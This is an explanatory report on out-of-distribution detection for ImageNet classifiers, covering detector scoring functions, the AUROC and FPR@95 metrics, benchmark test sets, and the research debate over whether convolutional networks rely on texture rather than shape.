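# Texture bias and semantic overlap in out-of-distribution detection on ImageNet

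## What detectors must do on ImageNet, and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising images that belong to none of the classes an image classifier has learned. Much of the research uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, such as lynx and French horn. A classifier trained on it assigns every image to one of these classes, so a separate rule, the detector, decides whether to accept the label. Detectors make errors particularly often on images dominated by a surface pattern and on images of a class that closely resembles one of the 1,000.

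A hexagonal pattern that passes for "honeycomb" is an error of the pattern kind. A black-footed cat, a small spotted wild cat from southern Africa, that passes for "lynx" is an error of resemblance. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, found both pictures, along with 653 others, in ImageNet's own validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers hold back for testing. None of the 655 shows any of the 1,000 classes. "Honeycomb" and "lynx" are the labels that ImageNet's original annotators gave the two pictures, so people made these mistakes before any detector did. Detectors do not do much better. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network that serves as a standard test model in this field, the best of 21 detectors accepted 80.2% of the 655 images as members of the training classes, at a setting where it also accepted 95% of the images that really are members. (That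 rate describes the whole set, not these two pictures in particular.)

### The task

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the training classes and OOD if it belongs to none. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, give the task a formal statement. The classifier has a set of labels, here the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classes of the OOD images have no member in common with it. A detector consists of a scoring function $S$, which turns each image $x$ into a single number, and a threshold $\lambda$:

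$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{OOD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Practitioners normally set the threshold using only ID images, because they don't know before deployment what the OOD images will look like or how many there will be.

Most detectors for ImageNet are post-hoc, meaning they apply a scoring rule to a trained classifier without retraining it. This takes little compute and does not change the classifier's accuracy, but the detector can use only what the classifier learned while being trained to distinguish 1,000 classes.

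Whether an image is OOD depends on its class, not its appearance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. A semantic shift introduces new classes, for which every label the model can give is wrong. A covariate shift changes how the images look but leaves the labels valid, as when cartoons replace photographs. Lynx is an ImageNet class, so a cartoon lynx is ID by this definition.

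Not every paper follows the convention. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts covariate-shifted images as ones a detector should flag, including ImageNet-C (photographs with corruptions such as noise and blur) and ImageNet-R (sketches, paintings and cartoons). "Full-spectrum" evaluation, one of the tests in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), instead counts such images as ID and penalises a detector for rejecting them. A detector that accepts a blurred lynx is therefore wrong under the first protocol and right under the second. The choice affects results a good deal. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) tested a common score, energy, on a vision transformer. Its average AUROC (explained below; 50% is chance) fell from 82.0% to 67.5%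 once covariate-shifted images counted as ID.

Researchers divide images with semantic shift into near-OOD images, whose classes are close to the training classes, and far-OOD images, whose classes are far from them. The black-footed cat is near-OOD. The hexagonal pattern is far-OOD if closeness refers to meaning, although its surface looks almost identical to a honeycomb's.

### From an image to a score

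Take the black-footed cat and a ResNet-50. The network passes the pixels through its layers and, just before the last one, arrives at a vector of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features $h(x)$. Training has arranged these features so that images of one class tend to lie close together. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit:

$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

Each class has its own column of weights in $W$, and its logit is large when the features line up with that column. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

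$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities sum to 1 whatever the picture shows. For a black-footed cat, which belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, all of the probability goes to wrong answers, and "lynx" can easily receive most of it.

Each step from features to logits to softmax probabilities discards information, so what a detector can detect depends on which of these it uses. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that some changes in the features leave every logit unchanged, so no rule based only on logits can register them. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them.

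The oldest of the basic scores takes it at the very end. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

Their reason was the empirical finding that OOD images tend to receive a lower top probability than images the classifier gets right. They did not recommend taking the probability at face value. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Detection still worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and real digits mostly scored even higher.

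Two other scores stop one step earlier, at the logits. The maximum logit is simply

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_c \, f_c(x)$$

and the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, combines all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a scaling constant, usually 1. The energy $E(x)$ is low for familiar images, so the minus sign makes a higher score mean "more likely ID", as with the other scores.

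The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an image the logits 9 for lynx, 6 for Egyptian cat and 5 for leopard. The MSP is 0.94, the maximum logit is 9 and the energy score is 9.07. If a second image produces 4, 1 and 0, the evidence for every class is weaker by 5, but the differences are the same. The MSP is still 0.94, while the maximum logit drops to 4 and the energy score to 4.07. Liu and colleagues give a real example of this sort from a small classifier with ten classes, where the softmax gave an ID image 1.0 and an OOD image 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

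The algebra behind this is short. With $T = 1$, taking the logarithm of the MSP gives

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues conclude that energy is the better score. On their ten-class problem, it cut the share of OOD images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six test sets.

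On ImageNet, energy's advantage over MSP is much less consistent. In tests by Wang and colleagues, energy clearly beat MSP on one vision transformer (an average AUROC of 94.9% against 89.4%) but clearly lost on a ResNet-50 variant (71.1% against 78.0%). One possible weakness, according to *TriScore* (2026), is that a trained network gives some classes systematically larger logits even when the evidence in the image is no stronger, and raw energy mixes this offset with the evidence. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit before computing the score.

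The energy score and the maximum logit seldom differ much. The energy score is never lower than the maximum logit, and with 1,000 classes it is higher by at most $\log 1000$, about 6.9, which happens only when all the logits are equal. When one class dominates, the two scores are nearly the same. Dai and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 82.0% for energy and 82.5% for maximum logit on the same transformer.

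The remaining two basic scores go back to the features and measure distance. For the Mahalanobis distance, one computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how far features usually stray from their class mean in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, in units of that usual spread:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

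The score measures displacement relative to the typical variation along each axis. If features typically vary by 4 along one axis and by 1 along another, a displacement of 4 along the first axis adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same displacement along the second adds 16. A detector using this score can therefore reject an image whose features are fairly close to a class mean, if they differ from it in a direction along which training features vary little.

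The k-nearest-neighbour score dispenses with class means. It scales each feature vector to length 1, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x) \rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image, $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 1$ a single stray training image nearby is enough for a high score. A larger $k$ requires a populated neighbourhood.

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores measure whether an image's features are unusual, while scores such as MSP measure whether the classifier's prediction is uncertain. None of the five formulas directly measures whether the image belongs to a training class. An OOD image can have ordinary features and receive a confident prediction, and the hexagonal pattern and the black-footed cat may well be examples.

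### AUROC and FPR@95

Papers mostly report two measures, which can give conflicting results. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Seventeen of the ID images score 10 or more, and the other three score 7, 5 and 2. The OOD images score 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The 20 ID images and 5 OOD images form 100 pairs. Each of the seventeen high-scoring ID images scores higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 85 pairs. The ID image with score 7 scores higher than four OOD images, the one with score 5 higher than three, and the one with score 2 higher than one. The total is 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 93%. A detector that guessed at random would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

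FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the ID images. Lower is better. Here the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so the threshold is 5 and it rejects only the ID image with score 2. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, those with scores 8 and 6, so the FPR@95 is 40%.

That sounds much worse than an AUROC of 93%, but both figures describe the same detector on the same images. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which nobody would use, while FPR@95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID images. If the ID image with score 5 had scored 3.5, the AUROC would only fall to 92%. But the threshold would have to drop to 3.5, which would let a third OOD image through and raise the FPR@95 to 60%.

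This happens with real data too. On EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best AUROC was 84.2% on their 655 images and 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, an older set of 50,000 images. The two sets look about equally hard by AUROC, but the best FPR@95 was 65.0% on the 655 images and 48.2% on IN1k-OOD.

Neither measure gives the share of accepted images that are OOD, because that share also depends on how common OOD images are. Suppose a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% receives 1,000 images. If 100 are OOD, it accepts 855 ID images and 40 OOD ones, so under 5% of the accepted images are OOD. If 500 are OOD, it accepts 475 ID images and 200 OOD ones, so about 30% of the accepted images are OOD.

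FPR@95 is also less precise on small test sets, where a one-point lead is weak evidence that one detector is better than another. Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that the standard error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ OOD images, a bound of just under 2 percentage points for 655 images and about 1.1 for 2,000.

### The usual test sets

Six collections of OOD images account for most published results on ImageNet.

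| Test set | Images | Content | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | Surface patterns in 47 categories, such as "honeycombed" and "dotted" | Acceptance on the strength of a pattern |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants of species that ImageNet-1K lacks | Acceptance of unfamiliar species, a mild test of close classes |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs from Flickr, with no class list fixed in advance | General failure on everyday pictures |
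| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Pictures of other classes to which a ResNet-50 gave a confident ImageNet-1K label | Confident errors of any kind |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 related classes from ImageNet-21K, ImageNet's larger parent collection | Acceptance of close classes |
| NINCO | 5,879 | Difficult images that people checked one by one for training classes | Acceptance of close classes, with few labelling errors to confuse the result |

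OpenOOD, the standard benchmarking framework, places SSB-hard and NINCO in the near-OOD group and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far-OOD group (*Representation Trajectories Matters*, 2026). Sources differ on the basis for this grouping. Krumpl and colleagues describe it as a scale of increasing dissimilarity in meaning. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the ImageNet split is based on how hard the sets proved in practice, because the 1,000 classes are too varied for a clean ordering by meaning.

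The two readings often agree. With the maximum logit on a vision transformer, Dai and colleagues got an AUROC of 93.1% on iNaturalist and 67.8% on SSB-hard. Textures, a "far" set, also fits this pattern when pictures that show training classes are excluded. For EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues report a best FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO, a "near" set, and 21.2% on the full Textures set, which includes such pictures. On a sample of 288 Textures images without them, the best FPR@95 was 9.7%.

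ImageNet-O consists of images on which a network had already failed, so low scores on it are partly due to how the images were selected. Wang and colleagues found that MSP, applied to a convolutional network called BiT, reached an AUROC of 57.1% on ImageNet-O, not far above chance, compared with 87.9% on iNaturalist. ImageNet-O is useful for showing that confident errors exist, but much less useful for estimating how common they are.

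The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of detector. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The type of OOD image (near, far, or one of two more artificial groups) explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor. The particular pairing of classifier and detector was second, at 21%. A detector can therefore improve its average over several test sets without getting better at rejecting patterns or close classes.

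### Texture bias, semantic overlap and label contamination

Texture bias is a model's tendency to classify objects by surface pattern rather than shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) treats it as typical of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Semantic overlap is closeness in meaning and appearance between an OOD class and a training class. It is a property of the classes, so it would remain even if the model had no texture bias. For example, a black-footed cat resembles a lynx in shape as well as in coat. Label contamination is a defect of the test data in which an image that the benchmark counts as OOD actually shows a training class. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong.

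The "honeycombed" category of the Textures dataset mixes texture bias with semantic overlap. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, ran the Textures images through a ResNet-50, which classified 73.1% of this category as "honeycomb". Some of that is surely texture bias, since the category includes bathroom tiles. But it also includes real honeycombs, for which "honeycomb" is the correct answer and the only mistake is to call them OOD. A hexagonal surface therefore led the network to a false "honeycomb" on at most 73.1% of the category. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports the same mixture for a detector: some of the detector's apparent errors on this category were real honeycombs, while it confidently rejected other patterns.

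One response is to delete the doubtful categories, as Wang and colleagues did with "honeycombed", "bubbly", "cobwebbed" and "spiralled", which overlap with ImageNet classes. This cut Textures from 5,640 images to 5,160. It removes the real honeycombs, but also the bathroom tiles, which are among the clearest cases of texture bias in the dataset. It also leaves two versions of Textures in use, and results on the two are not strictly comparable.

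Leaving contaminated images in the test set can inflate a detector's reported error rate. If 10 of 100 supposedly OOD images show training classes, a detector that wrongly accepts 18 of the 90 true OOD images has an error rate of 20%. If it also correctly accepts the other 10, the benchmark reports 28%. The inflation grows as the detector gets better at recognising training classes.

Two papers use "semantic overlap" to mean what this report calls label contamination. *A Functional Data Perspective* applies the phrase to Textures images that match an ImageNet class, and *Exploiting Local Flatness* gives it as the reason for excluding 1,305 images from a test set. This report keeps the terms separate because the two problems need different fixes. Semantic overlap, as with the black-footed cat, calls for a better detector, while label contamination, as with the real honeycomb, calls for a corrected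 label.

Texture bias and semantic overlap are harder to separate because one image can involve both. A black-footed cat has a spotted coat, as do many lynxes. If a detector accepts the cat, the cause may be the coat, the ears and build, or all of them together, and the score would be high in each case. Separating the causes requires images in which the pattern changes while the class stays the same, or the reverse.

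## How surface pattern alone can produce a confident class prediction

A ResNet-50 averages its features over the whole image just before it classifies. A weak resemblance that fills the image can therefore outweigh a strong one that covers a third of it. For example, a photo of a tiled wall can score higher for "honeycomb" than a photo of a honeycomb that fills less of the frame.

### Adding up local evidence

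A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, often 3 by 3, across its input and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Weights that respond to a dark line at a certain angle therefore respond to it anywhere in the picture. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, so its responses depend on larger areas and on combinations of features. Over several layers, lines combine into corners, and corners perhaps into a whole hexagon. The grid of positions also gets coarser in deeper layers. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 2,048 numbers.

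Global average pooling then takes the mean of the 49 vectors. If $h_i(x)$ is the vector in cell $i$, the penultimate features are

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} h_i(x)$$

The classification layer is linear, so it makes no difference whether the network averages first and applies the class weights afterwards, or the other way round. For class $c$, with weights $w_c$ and constant $b_c$,

$$f_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} w_c^\top h_i(x) + b_c$$

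The product $w_c^\top h_i(x)$ is the evidence that cell $i$ supplies for class $c$, and the logit is the average of this evidence over the 49 cells, plus a constant. The logit depends on how strong the evidence is and how many cells supply it, but not on how the cells are arranged, so shuffling their vectors would leave every logit unchanged.

In an invented example, each cell showing a hexagonal surface supplies 20 units of evidence for "honeycomb", everything else supplies none, and the constants and the other 999 logits are zero. A tiled wall that fills the frame supplies this evidence in all 49 cells, so its honeycomb logit, which is the average over the cells, is 20. A real honeycomb on a table supplies the same evidence per cell but covers only 15 cells, so its logit is 15 × 20 / 49, or about 6.1. If the wall were a poorer match and supplied only 10 units per cell, its logit would be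 10, still well above the honeycomb's.

| Picture | Evidence per cell | Cells | Maximum logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiled wall, close match | 20 | 49 | 20 | over 99.9% | 20.0 |
| Real honeycomb on a table | 20 | 15 | 6.1 | 31% | 7.3 |
| Tiled wall, poor match | 10 | 49 | 10 | 96% | 10.0 |

All three scores rank both walls above the real honeycomb. The order would reverse only if the wall's evidence fell below 6.1 units per cell, less than a third of the honeycomb's.

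The example simplifies in two ways. First, the other 34 cells are rarely neutral in a real photograph. Bees or a wooden frame may add evidence for "honeycomb", and the table adds evidence for other classes. Second, most of the picture can influence a cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 (this area is the cell's receptive field), not just the cell's own patch. A single cell could therefore in principle register the outline of a whole object, and pooling would preserve that. Whether ordinary training produces such cells is an empirical question.

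Classifying ImageNet images doesn't require much information about overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built variants of ResNet-50, called BagNets, whose features depend only on small patches of the image. They compute the class evidence for each patch and average it over the image, as in the formula above, so a BagNet has no information about how distant parts fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of images. Training a network to minimise its errors on ImageNet therefore only modestly favours learning overall shape.

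### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how networks classify images whose shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface statistics of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The shapes and textures came from 16 everyday categories, and four test networks had classified all the source pictures correctly. A ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" 81.4% for a plain patch of elephant skin and 63.9% for the cat covered in it.

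Their measure, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. Three older convolutional networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which are a simpler test. A network trained on photographs may fail on silhouettes merely because silhouettes look nothing like photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues put more weight on the repainted images.

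To test whether the architecture was responsible for texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, surface pattern no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. Results from a BagNet restricted to 9-pixel patches confirm that the repainting removed most of the useful local evidence. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% on the stylized version, where a ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

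Style transfer repaints the background of the test images as well as the object, so the texture occupies all 49 cells that are pooled and the shape only some of them. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, kept the same ResNet-50 and changed only the images. With the original images they measured a shape bias of 21.4%. Painting the background white raised it to 66.3%, and then halving the size of the object raised it to 87.7%. Halving an object's width and height leaves half of its outline but only a quarter of its textured area, so the shift towards shape matched their prediction. When they faded the background in gradually, the preference for texture rose linearly.

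Masking weakens texture, but the white background also makes the outline stand out more, so the jump to 66.3% isn't due to area alone. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier filled plain silhouettes with texture and still found a texture bias. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside an object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body, which style transfer keeps but a silhouette loses.

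Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found a similar effect in the penultimate features, without using the classification layer. They measured whether an image's features were more similar to those of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. For a standard ResNet-50, the same-shape image was more similar in only 2% of trials with the original backgrounds, but in slightly more than half with white ones. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no labels, reached nearly 100% with white backgrounds. The textured background therefore dominates the features that distance-based detectors rely on.

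### What training contributes

Pooling amplifies whatever evidence the cells contain, and training determines what that evidence is. Hermann and colleagues found that the training data and augmentation, the modification of that data during training, influence this evidence far more than the architecture does.

Standard training uses random crops, some of which cover as little as 8% of the image. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps plenty of its surface, so texture becomes a more reliable cue than shape. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. With random crops plus colour distortion, blur and noise, it reached 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the image raised it to 48.7%, and adding stronger distortions and longer training raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%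 over these changes.

Changes to the architecture had much less effect. A ResNet-50 that used attention (which weights neighbouring positions by their content) instead of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version. The training objective had a moderate effect, which augmentation could match. A network trained without labels using SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, while supervised training with the same augmentations gave 40.4%.

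Convolutional networks have no inherent difficulty with shape either. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on large letters composed of many small copies of another letter, and it learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Even the texture-biased ImageNet model retains shape information until late in the network. A linear classifier using the outputs of its last convolutional layer could identify the shape in cue-conflict images 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Its accuracy on shape dropped after global average pooling, as the formula implies it would if some of the shape information lay in the arrangement of the cells.

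### Textures without objects

In a cue-conflict image, texture and shape indicate different classes. An OOD pattern often has no conflicting shape, so a classifier's response to texture alone is more relevant. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) ran 362,880 synthetic images of 56 kinds of texture through several ImageNet classifiers and used the predictions to compute a Texture Association Value (TAV) for every pair of a texture and an object class.

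The calculation starts from $N_{ij}$, the number of images of texture $i$ that the network assigns to class $j$. Two proportions follow from it:

$$PT_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}} \qquad\qquad PO_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of texture $i$'s images that the model classifies as class $j$. $PO_{ij}$ is the share of images classified as class $j$ that have texture $i$. Both should be high for a strong association. If the model classifies most grids as "window screen" but does the same with most stripes and dots, "window screen" is not specifically associated with grids.

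Hoak and colleagues also want to discount textures whose images scatter over many classes, and classes that attract many textures. They measure the scatter by entropy, which is zero when everything falls into one category and grows as the distribution evens out:

$$TH_i = -\sum_j PT_{ij}\log PT_{ij} \qquad\qquad OH_j = -\sum_i PO_{ij}\log PO_{ij}$$

The product of all four terms is the association value:

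$$TAV_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1-TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1-OH_j)$$

To work as intended, the formula must divide each entropy by its maximum, but the printed version omits this step. Without it, the entropy over 1,000 classes can reach 6.9, and two negative factors could multiply to a positive score for a thoroughly scattered texture.

With that correction, suppose the model classifies 80% of grid images as "window screen" and 20% as one other class, and that 80% of its "window screen" predictions come from grid images and 20% from images of one other texture. The TAV is then 0.8 × 0.93 × 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.52. If a texture's images are instead split evenly among ten classes, and the predictions for each class come evenly from five textures, the TAV is about 0.008.

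The strongest associations are mostly intuitive, such as grids with window screens and waffled surfaces with waffle irons, but others are less so, such as paisley with aprons. The most important result for OOD detection, which doesn't require the TAV, is that ResNet-50 assigned more than 25,000 of the texture images, about 7% of the collection, to an object class with over 96% confidence. A few of the generated patterns may well depict a real object, such as a window screen, but the number is large enough to establish that texture alone can suffice for a confident prediction.

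### A partly circular result

Hoak and colleagues also claim that texture bias explains "natural adversarial examples", ordinary photographs that classifiers confidently misclassify. In over 90% of the 7,500 such photographs in ImageNet-A, the texture the researchers identified differed from the typical texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it matched the typical texture of the wrongly predicted class and not that of the true class.

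The difficulty is how they identified the textures. Their method takes the network's softmax output for a photograph, $p(x)$, and finds the texture whose row of association values points most nearly in the same direction:

$$TID(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x)\cdot TAV_i}{\lVert p(x)\rVert\,\lVert TAV_i\rVert}$$

This formula depends on the pixels only through the network's prediction, so when that prediction is confident, the predicted class almost entirely determines the "texture in the image". Suppose a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a dragonfly "honeycomb" with a probability of 97%. Nearly all the weight in the softmax vector is then on "honeycomb", and the best match is the texture most closely tied to that class. A photograph of a plain grey cat with the same softmax output would get the same texture.

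ImageNet-A contains only photographs with wrong predictions, so the identified texture will usually differ from the true class's texture, whatever caused the error. If the 1,000 classes were spread evenly over the 56 textures, two unrelated classes would share a texture about 2% of the time. A mismatch rate above 90% is therefore roughly what we would expect even if texture had nothing to do with these errors. The paper also finds that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs differs by up to 66% depending on whether the image has its class's dominant texture. This finding has the same problem, because the method tends to assign a misclassified photograph the texture of the wrong class.

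The method is only partly circular. Ten graduate students looked at ImageNet validation photographs and picked the best of four textures for each, and they agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a ResNet-50 classifies most validation photographs correctly, and the texture associated with the right class will normally be visible on the object, so the students would have had to examine misclassified photographs to support the claim about ImageNet-A. Hoak and colleagues do show several ImageNet-A photographs with honeycomb-like surfaces that the network classified as honeycombs. These are independent evidence because anyone can look at them, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence about the other thousands. Texture bias probably causes some natural adversarial examples, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many.

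### The case against texture bias

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) rejects the conclusion that Geirhos and colleagues drew from cue conflict, and identifies three flaws in the design. First, the transferred texture carries colour and fragments of outline, either of which may explain a "texture" answer. Second, the texture also covers the background, which favours texture in any network that aggregates over positions, an imbalance Wolff and Wolff had measured. Third, the human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

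They instead weaken one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. They disrupt shape by cutting the picture into square tiles and shuffling them, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They reduce texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale. The test used 800 photographs from 16 categories, and the table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of the original.

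| Cue suppressed | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this dependence. Because the architecture is the same, the second column supports Hermann and colleagues' earlier point about training.

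The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven because the two manipulations differ in strength. Using almost the same bilateral filter, Burgert and colleagues found that about 52% of their texture measure remained, whereas shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of their shape measure. The 80% figure is therefore the accuracy with roughly half the texture removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where tiles meet, which may lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

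The choice of photographs probably also made the network look better than it is, since most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average retained accuracy was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. The order was still the same, and held in 88% of the classes.

The shuffling results also show how large the image features used by a ResNet-50 are. The tiles in a 3 by 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, and the network keeps most of its accuracy when they are shuffled. In a 6 by 6 grid the tiles are about 37 pixels wide, and it loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy. If the evidence came from patches of around 9 pixels, most would stay intact even in the finer grid, and the loss should be small. So the pieces that matter seem to be some tens of pixels across, the size of an ear or a wheel in many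 photographs, and their arrangement matters much less. This is still a sum of local evidence, but from larger pieces than the word "texture" suggests.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures from the same 16 tiles, which form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A ResNet-50 recognised both pictures in 16.7% of pairs, where chance is about 1%. SigLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images, recognised both in 77.8%. In every layer of the ResNet-50, including the last, two pictures of different animals made from the same tiles had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made from different tiles.

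Doshi and colleagues also found that training on stylized images greatly increased shape bias but barely improved performance on the anagrams. Across 86 models, masking the background of the cue-conflict images raised shape-bias scores about as much as stylized training did. A higher score can therefore mean that a network has become less sensitive to texture without getting better at using shape.

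### Whether texture suffices and whether it is needed

Hoak and colleagues found confident predictions from texture alone, and Burgert and colleagues found that networks cope fairly well with reduced texture. Both results can hold because a logit is a sum, so texture can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Suppose a class needs a logit of 10 to win, and a photograph of the object supplies 12 through its shape and 12 through its texture. The class would win with either one alone.

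OOD detection can fail when surface pattern alone is enough for a confident class prediction. A tiled wall fools the classifier if its surface produces a high score for "honeycomb", even if the classifier could also have recognised a honeycomb by its outline.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner measurement of sufficiency in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They object that shape bias, as a ratio, hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that is right about the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% would get the same score as one with 80% and 20%. In practice, Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5%, which came from 11.7% shape answers and 48.4% texture answers. The other 40% of its answers matched neither cue.

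Kim and colleagues instead made separate shape-only and texture-only images from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglass, and ten with distinctive textures, such as brain coral. On average, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose the right class out of all 1,000 for 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes. The labels came from the source pictures, so this result avoids the circularity of the ImageNet-A analysis. But the texture classes were picked for their recognisable surfaces, so accuracy on textures would surely be lower for the average class.

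A new preference score uses the rank of the correct class among the network's predictions: first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3, and so on. The preference for texture is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For a standard ResNet-50 it was 0.49, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The shapes and textures come from different classes and never appear in the same picture, so the 0.49 means that the network recognises both about equally well, but it doesn't predict which cue the network would follow if an image contained both.

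The claim that convolutional networks generally prefer texture to shape now looks weak, because much of the original effect depended on textured backgrounds. Burgert and colleagues' experiments do not test whether texture alone can produce a confident prediction, and that claim has held up.

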